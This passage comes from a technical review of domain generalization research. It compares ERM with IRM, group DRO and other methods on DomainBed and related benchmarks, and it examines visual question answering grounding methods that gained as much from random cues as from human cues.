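This required training 58,000 models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reserved 20% of each environment's data for picking models, and used three rules for step 3. Training-environment validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on reserved data from the training environments. Leave-one-out validation trains extra models, each omitting one training environment, and picks the settings that do best on the omitted environments. Test-environment validation picks the model that does best on reserved data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this last rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, since real users have no data from the test environment.

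The table shows percent accuracy for ERM and five of its rivals. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across environments.

| Method | Colored MNIST, training-environment validation | Average of seven datasets, same rule | Colored MNIST, test-environment validation | Average of seven datasets, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 66.6 | 57.8 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
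| V-REx | 51.8 | 65.6 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 | 64.8 | 61.1 | 67.9 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 51.5 | 66.1 | 57.0 | 67.7 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 67.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |

Under these two rules, no method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say the same of leave-one-out validation, although CORAL leads by 1.8 points there in their own results. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

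IRM's lower average comes almost entirely from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 70.6% and ERM 70.9%. The experimental design makes a near-tie more likely, because the random search can pick a penalty weight so small that a method behaves like ERM.

The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the five datasets without digits from 58.0% to 63.3%. Earlier papers had often used the smaller network, so part of ERM's strong showing against published results came from the larger network. On PACS, ERM reached 85.5%, below the best published result of 87.8%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that a negative result like theirs holds only for the setting they tested.

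### Choosing hyperparameters on test-like data

Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset built around a spurious correlation that reverses, and the selection rule determines its result. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. When the 10% environment is the test, colour is the best predictor in training, so ERM relies on it and scores about 10%. When either of the other environments is the test, colour agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time on average in training, so ERM relies on shape and can score up to 75%. Scores of 10%, 75% and 75% average 53.3%, close to the 51.5% ERM actually scored.

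A model that always used shape would average 75%. Some of IRM's 20 runs may have produced such a model, but it would not have been selected using validation data from the training environments. With the 10% environment held out, a colour-based model is right on 85% of that data and a shape-based one on at most 75%. The shape-based model does better when the validation data come from the test environment, and IRM's score rises from 52.0% to 67.7%.

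Tuning on test-like data also raises ERM's score, by 6.3 points, although the method itself is unchanged. If a researcher tuned IRM on test-like data and ERM on training data, IRM would appear to beat ERM by 16.2 points. When both are tuned on test-like data, IRM still leads by 9.9 points, but achieving that lead requires labelled data from the environment where the correlation reverses.

Leave-one-out validation is a poor substitute on Colored MNIST because only two environments remain for training. Each cross-validation model trains on just one of them, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with. With this method, IRM scored 40.3% and ERM 36.7%, both worse than guessing.

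Selection on test data can create a gain even between identical methods. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because of factors such as random starting weights. The best of 20 runs will then be about 2.8 points above the mean, and the best of five about 1.7. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a new method and five of ERM would report an improvement of about one point, as large as the biggest lead that most DomainBed methods could achieve. The penalty weights for adversarial regularization on VQA-CP were also chosen by test score, so the reported gains may be inflated in the same way.

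Repeating the study also changed some rankings. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) reported that IRM beat ERM on average under test-environment validation, by 69.2% to 68.9%. A year later, IRM trailed ERM by 1.8 points, mostly because its scores on DomainNet and Office-Home had dropped. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

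### From WILDS to the comparisons of 2025 and 2026

WILDS, another benchmark from the same period, has ten datasets, including satellite images and microscope images of tissue, with shifts that occur in practice. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), even methods that excelled on synthetic tasks still had large performance gaps on these natural shifts.

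Researchers have proposed many methods since these two benchmarks appeared several years ago. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) still found that no proposal convincingly beat ERM across standard benchmarks. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that methods do not consistently beat ERM, and attributes this to theories that assume many diverse environments or some knowledge of the test environment. This explanation agrees with the results on IRM with too few environments.

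In 2026, some newer methods do better than ERM, but IRM is not one of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these accuracies on PACS:

| Method | Sketches held out | Average of four environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| IRM | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| CORAL | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| Fishr | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| SAGM | 81.0 | 86.4 |

Fishr makes the variance of the gradients similar across environments, so it uses environment labels. SAGM finds parameters at which the loss stays low when they change slightly, and does not need those labels. By the definition used here, SAGM is a generic regularizer, and it has the highest average in the table. The table's ERM baseline is also 1.7 points below the one in DomainBed, which would have tied with Fishr.

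*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) shows how much a gain can depend on the training set-up. With a frozen pretrained network, its causal method improved average accuracy by about two to four points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. When the whole network was trained, the method scored 95.0% on PACS photographs, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. But photographs are the easiest environment, and ERM had already scored 93.2% on them with the frozen network. With that same frozen network, ERM scored 37.6% on sketches, so comparing the methods on sketches after training the whole network would be more informative.

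Pretraining also complicates the comparison. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not specify how to treat pretrained weights, which can carry information about the supposedly unseen environment. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds the standard benchmarks too easy for large models such as CLIP, which were trained on images and captions from the web, and gives contamination of the pretraining data as a possible reason. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about web-scale datasets in general. A high score for ERM may therefore show only that the network was pretrained on similar images, such as sketches.

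### Group DRO and networks that fit everything

Group DRO, which the first section compared with ERM, solves this problem:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of R_g(θ)

To train a network on this objective, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q_g for each group. A training step draws an example from some group g, computes its loss ℓ, and makes two updates:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · ℓ), after which all the weights are rescaled to add up to one

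θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ

The numbers η_q and η_θ are step sizes. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 2 and 0.1, and η_q is 0.01. After each weight has been updated 100 times, the first group has about 6.7 times the weight of the second. But if the network fits every example and both losses are 0.0001, the weights stay practically equal, and the gradients they multiply are close to zero. A network with zero loss on every training example minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives.

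This explains why group DRO needed strong weight decay or early stopping on Waterbirds and CelebA. The strong weight decay coefficient was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. On MultiNLI, more weight decay did not help, but with early stopping group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

Even with strong weight decay, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. On Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for waterbirds on land and 1.0 point for landbirds on land, the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%,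 while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

Group DRO has a harder task in DomainBed because its groups there are whole environments. When the training environments of Colored MNIST have colour correlations of 80% and 90%, a model that relies on colour does worse in the 80% environment, but colour still predicts the label better than shape does there. Minimizing the worst-group loss therefore doesn't discourage the model from using colour. If groups were defined by label and colour together, the worst group would consist of the images whose colour suggests the wrong label.

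### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

A simpler way to use group labels is to balance the groups and train as usual. On Waterbirds, balancing stops the background from predicting the type of bird. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. Sampling each group equally often raises their share to 25%, so each of these images appears about 21 times as often during training. Another way to balance the groups is to discard images until every group has 56, which leaves 224 of 4,795.

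Sagawa and colleagues compared the first version with group DRO, and tuned every method for worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| Dataset | ERM | Balanced groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Balancing provided most of the gain on the two image datasets and none on MultiNLI, where the network seemed to overemphasize the rare group at the expense of the others. If the loss is convex, some fixed weighting of the data always gives the same solution as group DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0. Once a network fits all its data, reweighting has little effect, for the same reason that group DRO has little effect. Discarding examples avoids this problem because the network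 cannot memorize exceptions to a correlation that is no longer in the data.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022) that balancing the data matched more complicated methods without adding hyperparameters, and that group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson went further the same year, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network with ERM, then retrain only its last layer on a small group-balanced set of examples. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, compare these approaches on four datasets. In their version of Colored MNIST, colour matches the class in 99.5% of training images. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B contain photographs with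 other spurious cues. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, balanced classes | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| ERM, balanced groups | 90.0 | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.5 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 58.7 | 74.1 | 71.3 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 77.5 |

Training on balanced groups beat group DRO on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Waterbirds, group DRO was 1.4 points ahead, but Fazla and Hashemi took its figure from earlier work, as they did for last-layer retraining on the first two datasets. Ordinary training on an even smaller subset of Waterbirds, apparently a random group-balanced tenth, reached 92.7%, higher than anything in the table. On Colored MNIST, the same procedure gave 71.7%, about ten points less than balancing the full dataset.

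Retraining the last layer only reweights the features it receives, so a frozen ERM network that reaches 92.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds this way must already represent the birds well. ERM's failure on Waterbirds then comes mostly from how the last layer combines bird and background. IRM and adversarial regularization try to change the representation itself, which may be unnecessary on such data. However, these networks usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the useful features may come from pretraining rather than ERM on the biased data. Unlike IRM, last-layer retraining also needs group labels for the balanced set.

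### Inferring the groups

Group labels are expensive, and collecting them requires knowing the spurious attribute in advance. Several methods therefore try to infer groups or environments from the mistakes of a model trained in the ordinary way.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel introduced one such method, EIIL, in *Environment inference for invariant learning* (2021). EIIL trains a reference model with ERM, keeps it fixed, and searches for the split of the training data into two environments that maximizes the reference model's IRMv1 penalty. It then passes these environments to a method such as IRM or group DRO.

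The colour predictor from the section on IRMv1 shows what this split looks like. It had a logit of 1.735 and a penalty of 0.015 in the original training environments. The penalty is largest when one environment contains every image whose colour agrees with the label and the other contains the rest. The two derivatives are then

1.735 × (0.85 − 1) ≈ −0.26

1.735 × (0.85 − 0) ≈ 1.47

and their squares add up to about 2.24, roughly 150 times the original penalty. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both new environments, so IRM has a much clearer reason to prefer it.

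The method depends on the reference model using the spurious feature. If the reference model used shape, the split would separate correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones, shape would look unstable, and IRM would discard it. If the reference model memorized every example, all the derivatives would be close to zero and the split would be uninformative.

In the figures that Fazla and Hashemi collected, EIIL reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% on Colored MNIST, 16 points above ERM with balanced classes. On Waterbirds it reached 77.2%, four points below the same baseline. The original papers used weaker ERM baselines, which made the inferred environments look more useful.

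*Discovering environments with XRM* (Pezeshki et al., 2024) addresses memorization by training two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network makes a confident mistake on an example from the other's half, the other network learns to imitate that mistake, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. After training, an example's environment depends on whether the network that did not train on it, and so cannot have memorized it, classifies it correctly. Pezeshki and colleagues report that methods using these environments match the worst-group accuracy of methods using human annotations.

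Fazla and Hashemi use a similar idea to select data for ERM. Their first network gives extra weight to examples that are easy for it, so it learns mainly the spurious feature. A second network learns what the first one missed. They keep examples that are hard for the first network and choose the rest using the second network's losses. Without group labels, ordinary training on a tenth of the data, selected this way, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.9% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on Colored MNIST, 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B. Average accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 98.0% to 92.8%.

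All these methods assume that the feature a network learns first is the spurious one. Pooled data cannot confirm this, because if one feature agrees with the label 85% of the time and another 75%, the data look the same whichever correlation will change later.

### Whether the benchmarks test for spurious correlations

ERM's good results could also mean that the benchmarks are unsuitable. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that are more accurate on data like the training set also tend to have higher OOD accuracy. A harmful spurious correlation should produce the opposite pattern, because relying on it raises a model's accuracy on familiar data but lowers it on new data.

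In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and shape 75%. If colour agreed 80% of the time in a new environment, a model that follows colour would still beat one that follows shape by five percentage points. Relying on colour becomes a disadvantage only when its agreement falls below 75%. A benchmark with milder shifts would therefore reward reliance on the spurious correlation, which IRM is supposed to prevent.

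Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They examine leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and find that most still show accuracy on the line. They suggest natural interventions, such as a pandemic, as a source of better tests, and advise against averaging results across datasets, which is how DomainBed's headline figures are calculated. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of a spurious feature. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis.

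Averages within one dataset can also mislead. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* uses a search procedure called OODSelect to find coherent subsets of common test sets in which "accuracy on the line", the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, breaks down. Because the search looks for examples on which otherwise good models fail, the subsets need to be checked on models that were not used in the search before they count as evidence of a spurious correlation.

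Zhou and colleagues' theory supports a compatible conclusion. Methods that use groups or environments have an advantage on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA because the spurious signals there are strong and lie in few dimensions, whereas the shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve more dimensions. But in their own test on a version of Colored MNIST, IRM's lead over ERM was small and shrank with more data. With 500 training examples, IRM scored 72%, ERM 69% and a model without access to colour 82%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91%, 90% and 93%, respectively.

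The criticism of the benchmarks explains why ERM does well on PACS or VLCS, but it does not show that IRM would beat it elsewhere. Colored MNIST has exactly the kind of shift Salaudeen and colleagues ask for, and IRM beat ERM there by only half a point under training-environment validation. Under leave-one-out validation IRM led by 3.6 points, but both methods did worse than guessing. Waterbirds also has this kind of shift, but the large gains there came from using group labels, and balancing the data with those labels worked about as well as group DRO.

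### Lopez-Paz's position in 2026

In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz grants that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited" and gives two reasons. A label contains only a few bits of information, which leaves many possible mechanisms open, and IRM's two-level optimization problem is so hard to solve that researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1.

Lopez-Paz still defends invariance as a goal and proposes looking for it in the answers of language models. The idea builds on work by Gupta and colleagues, who treat the context of a prediction as its environment. Their model receives earlier unlabelled examples from the test environment along with each new input, so it can adapt to that environment instead of discarding everything specific to it. Without such examples, it behaves like ERM.

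The 2026 proposal has four steps, with an optional fifth:

1. Take a question.
2. Ask the language model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
3. Generate an answer from each of these perspectives.
4. Ask the model what stays the same across the answers, and return that.
5. Optionally, train the model on the question and the resulting answer.

For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than IRM because a written explanation can reveal a shortcut that can't be seen from the label alone. For example, a model might explain that it called a bird a waterbird because there is water in the picture. This reveals the shortcut only if the explanation matches how the model reached its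 answer.

The paper reports no experiments on this procedure. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that one model's answers are not independent sources, so an error found throughout the training text would persist across perspectives. The procedure also does not specify which perspectives to include, and IRM has the same problem with environments. A test would need to compare the procedure with a majority vote over the same number of answers to the unchanged question, and with a control that uses irrelevant perspectives.

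## Visual question answering methods that work equally well with random cues

HINT and SCR are visual question answering methods that use human annotations to teach a model which parts of an image matter for a question. In the original papers, they raised accuracy by seven to ten percentage points on VQA-CP v2, whose test set roughly reverses the answer frequencies of the training set. Research on spurious correlations rarely includes controls with irrelevant information, but Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran several on these two methods in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. When they replaced the annotations with random numbers, they got practically the same gains.

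### How HINT and SCR use human cues

Both methods fine-tune UpDn, the network from the adversarial experiments, which receives an image as a list of detected regions, each described by a vector. HINT comes from Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*. Its cues are attention maps from an earlier experiment, in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer a question. The maps cover about 6% of the VQA data. If E_in is the average attention inside a region and E_out the average outside it, the region's human importance is

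s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

A region that people sharpened four times as much as the rest of the image scores 0.8.

The model's own sensitivity to a region, α, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's vector, summed over the vector's components. HINT finds all pairs of regions that s and α rank in opposite orders, and minimizes

Σ |α_r − α_r′| over those pairs + λ · (ordinary loss)

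Selvaraju and colleagues also tried aligning the human maps with UpDn's attention weights, which determine how much of each region's vector enters the later layers. Accuracy on VQA-CP barely changed, at 39.4% compared with 39.5% without this alignment. They attribute this to the later layers, which can ignore a region even when its attention weight is high. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

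SCR, or self-critical reasoning, comes from Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*. It needs only a set I of about six regions, at least one of which should matter for the answer. Writing S(a, i) for the sensitivity of answer a to region i, and a* for the correct answer, the first of its two losses is

min over i in I of Σ max(S(a*, j) − S(a*, i), 0), summed over the regions j outside I

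The first loss is zero once some region in the set influences the correct answer at least as much as every region outside it. The second loss reduces the sensitivity to that same region of any wrong answer that the model ranks above the correct one. For example, bedrooms are common in the training data, so models often mistake bathrooms for bedrooms. The second loss makes the sink count less towards "bedroom".

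Wu and Mooney reached 49.5% with regions taken from people's written explanations of their answers and 49.2% with the attention maps. A version without human annotation, which looked for objects named in the question or the answer, scored 48.5%. UpDn scored 39.7%, so the human annotations accounted for only about one of the ten points gained.

### Irrelevant and random cues

Shrestha and colleagues trained UpDn in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it with HINT on the questions with attention maps, or with SCR on those with written explanations. They repeated this with three kinds of placebo:

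- irrelevant cues, which replace each importance score s with 1 − s
- fixed random cues, drawn once for each region from the numbers between 0 and 1
- variable random cues, drawn again on every pass through the data

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The models in the VQA v2 columns were trained on VQA v2, which has similar answer frequencies in training and testing.

| Cues | HINT, VQA-CP v2 test | SCR, VQA-CP v2 test | HINT, VQA-CP v2 training | SCR, VQA-CP v2 training | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
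|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Variable random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Variable random cues produced the full gain even though a model cannot learn from them where to look, since a region marked important on one pass may be marked unimportant on the next.

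Every version also had lower training accuracy, by 8 to 14 points on VQA-CP v2, and lost accuracy on VQA v2. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small improvement on VQA v2, but for that dataset they applied the ordinary loss to all the training questions, including those without attention maps. Shrestha and colleagues also found a small improvement with that procedure, but when they fine-tuned only on questions with cues, as on VQA-CP, accuracy on VQA v2 fell throughout fine-tuning.

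Models trained with human cues and models trained with placebos were also both right or both wrong on 89% to 92% of the test questions. Their overlap with the original UpDn, measured the same way, was 81% to 86%, though UpDn's much lower accuracy meant it could not have been much above 92%. The placebo versions of HINT overlapped more with each other, at 94% to 97%, than with the human version. Human cues therefore changed some answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

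### A loss that pushes every score towards zero

If the gains come from fitting the training data less closely, a method with no cues at all should achieve them too. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with the loss

BCE(p, y) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

where p contains the model's scores for all candidate answers, y contains the correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The second term penalizes any score above zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. With this loss, fine-tuning on a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, and fine-tuning on all of it gave 48.2%. Training accuracy was 78.0% and 75.7%, respectively.

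The results by type of question show where the gain comes from:

| Training | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1 | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human cues | 48.2 | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, variable random cues | 48.1 | 67.1 | 13.9 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human cues | 49.1 | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, variable random cues | 49.2 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Zero-answer loss, 1% of data | 48.9 | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

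Nearly all of the improvement comes from yes/no questions. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that all these methods weaken the learned tendency to answer "no", which helps only because "yes" is the more frequent answer in the test set. Accuracy hardly improved on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects.

It is less obvious why pushing all the scores down should change which answer comes first. Suppose an answer is correct for a share π of the training examples that look alike to the model. The average loss for its score p is

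−π log p − (1 − π + λ) log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = π/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a "no" that is correct 70% of the time gets a score of 0.35 and a "yes" that is correct 30% of the time gets 0.15, so "no" still wins. A flexible network trained to the end would give the same answers as before.

The gain must therefore depend on stopping before that point, and Shrestha and colleagues report results after only eight passes with a low learning rate. At the start of fine-tuning, the extra term pushes each answer's logit down in proportion to its current score, so in this example it pushes "no" down more than twice as hard as "yes". Before the network has adjusted how it uses the image, this probably shrinks the advantage that the question's wording gives "no", so weaker visual evidence can change the answer to "yes".

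### How far the placebo result goes

Shrestha and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the versions with human cues and the placebos, with p-values of 0.3 or more. A small or noisy test can miss a real effect, but this one had about 220,000 questions. At that size, chance in the choice of questions would shift the difference between two versions by at most about 0.3 points in 95% of cases. Variation between training runs adds some uncertainty, but human cues are very unlikely to have provided a benefit anywhere near the eight or nine points gained.

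Equal overall scores can hide differences between question types. With human cues, SCR scored 2.9 points higher than with variable random cues on questions that are neither yes/no nor numerical, but 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions. The zero-answer loss, which uses no cues, did almost as well on the first group as SCR with human cues. Random cues therefore probably lowered SCR's accuracy on that group, and their larger gain on yes/no questions hid this in the overall score. On VQA v2, HINT lost one to two points less with human cues than with placebos, whereas SCR did as well with random cues as with human ones.

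Human cues did improve visual grounding. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant ones. By this measure, 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's were properly grounded, more than with any placebo. With 36 regions, as in Wu and Mooney's experiments, a region picked at random would be among the top three about 8% of the time. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and human attention rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with human cues and to about 0.05 with random ones. For SCR, irrelevant cues gave a higher correlation than human cues, 0.06 compared with 0.03. Human annotations therefore improved grounding slightly, at least in HINT, but accuracy did not depend on this improvement.

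The placebo gains have another possible explanation. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that people annotated only some of the training questions, and that the answers to these happen to be distributed more like those in the test set. Fine-tuning on these questions could therefore help regardless of the cues. Two results suggest that this explains at most part of the gains. Aligning attention weights with the same human maps produced no gain, and the zero-answer loss worked on random subsets and on the full training set. Fine-tuning on the annotated questions with only the ordinary loss would test this explanation directly.

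### How VQA-CP rewards knowing its construction

Teney and colleagues, whose team included everyone who wrote the random-cue study, measured how much a method can gain on VQA-CP just by exploiting the reversed answer frequencies. Their simplest method ignores the image and most of the question. It looks up how often each answer followed the same opening words in training, inverts those frequencies and samples an answer from the result. Another method trains an ordinary network and then excludes its highest-scoring answer. A third, more realistic method pairs each question with the image from another question and penalizes a high score for the correct answer. This discourages the network from answering from the question alone, much as the question-only adversary does. Teney and colleagues also held out 8,000 training questions to measure accuracy when the answer frequencies match those in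 training.

| Method | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.02 | 24.4 |
| Network without its top answer | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| Random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| Random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 |

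Random guessing beat every published method of the time on yes/no and number questions. The random-image penalty scored highest overall with λ at 12, but lost more than ten points on the held-out data. With λ at 5, it gained two points on the "other" questions and lost about five on the held-out data. Teney and colleagues take the gain as a sign of some real improvement. Someone who chose λ by the overall test score would pick the version that mostly exploits the reversal.

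The usual check for harm, which is to retrain the method on VQA v2 and report its accuracy there, would not reveal this. Answers such as "yes" and "no" are much more balanced in that dataset, so there is little imbalance to invert. The version with λ at 12 lost only 2.7 points when retrained on VQA v2. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on the "other" questions.

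Scores on VQA-CP v2 have risen since. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.3% with LXMERT, a larger pretrained network. But the pattern that Teney and colleagues criticized persists. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (2026) lists five recent methods built on UpDn that score between 59% and 62%. Four of them reach 88% or 89% on yes/no questions, but the five score between 45% and 50% on "other" questions, compared with 45% for UpDn. Four of the five report a score on VQA v2, and all four fall below UpDn there. According to the paper, many others omit that score.

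### VisFIS and cues that do matter

The placebo result concerns two particular methods on one benchmark. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, set out to show that a model can learn something from human cues. VisFIS adds four terms to the ordinary loss. The model must:

- answer correctly when it receives only the relevant regions
- give every answer the same probability when it receives only irrelevant regions
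- have gradients near zero for the irrelevant regions
- have gradients that agree with the human importance scores

Ying and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, GQA has generated questions about annotated photographs, and VQA-HAT has VQA questions with human attention maps. They made the answer frequencies differ between training and test data and chose models on separate validation data. On VQA-HAT, they scored only the "other" questions. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

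| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden, no human cues | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR's loss | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Random cues made VisFIS worse than ordinary training, partly because its more demanding losses then require the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer and to be uncertain about regions that do. The gap between human and random cues therefore exaggerates the benefit of human cues. VisFIS still leads the best run that used no cues, which is a fairer comparison, by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. It also improved accuracy on data like the training set for all three datasets, which would not be expected of a method that only weakened the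 learned answer frequencies.

The same table supports Shrestha and colleagues' conclusion about the older methods. Neither the HINT loss nor the SCR loss significantly beat the best training without cues on any of the three datasets.

Ying and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to answer correctly when the regions its gradients marked as most important matched the human ones, but only if hiding and keeping regions confirmed that the model depended on them. In that case, the probability of a correct answer was about 90% for the closest match and about 12.5% for the poorest. Across whole models, however, measures of correct reasoning did not improve predictions of OOD accuracy. The correlation was 0.86 using ordinary accuracy alone and 0.85 with the reasoning measures added.

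### Missing objects and tests that require the image

A cue can help only if the model receives the relevant object. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that object detectors supplied all the necessary information for only 30% of their GQA training questions. The cues were also imprecise, because matching by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, and fewer than half of those had the right content.

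Reich and Schultz therefore added the missing objects to the training data and corrected the cues. Under the usual conditions, HINT lowered OOD accuracy by 1.4 points and VisFIS raised it by 0.9. Under the corrected conditions, HINT raised it by 1.1 points and VisFIS by 3.3, compared with a model trained on the same corrected objects without cues. On test questions with complete visual information, all four methods tested did better with precise cues than with imprecise ones, though SCR did so by only 0.4 points. Precise and imprecise cues differ less than real and random ones, but this result is evidence that the content of the cues matters. On VQA-HAT, where the annotations are sparser and the questions often require common sense, they found no consistent benefit.

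Accuracy on these benchmarks may also fail to reflect better grounding. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that in a proper OOD test, a model should not be able to answer correctly without using the relevant part of the image. On VQA-CP v2, only about 28% of UpDn's correct answers were well grounded by their measure. Better grounding for the other 72% would not raise accuracy, since those answers are already correct. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, had already found with this measure that neither grounding nor accuracy predicted the other well.

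In a stricter test, Reich and Schultz changed the object in the model's input and kept the question. If the answer was "cat", they replaced the cat with a dog, a bird or another animal. UpDn's accuracy was 16.3% on the altered inputs, compared with 40.1% on the originals. After training with the missing objects added, it reached 64.4%, and nearly all of its correct answers were well grounded. The answer frequencies in training had not changed, so forgetting them cannot explain the improvement. However, the test used simplified inputs, in which word vectors for an object's name and properties replaced image features.

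### Placebos in later work

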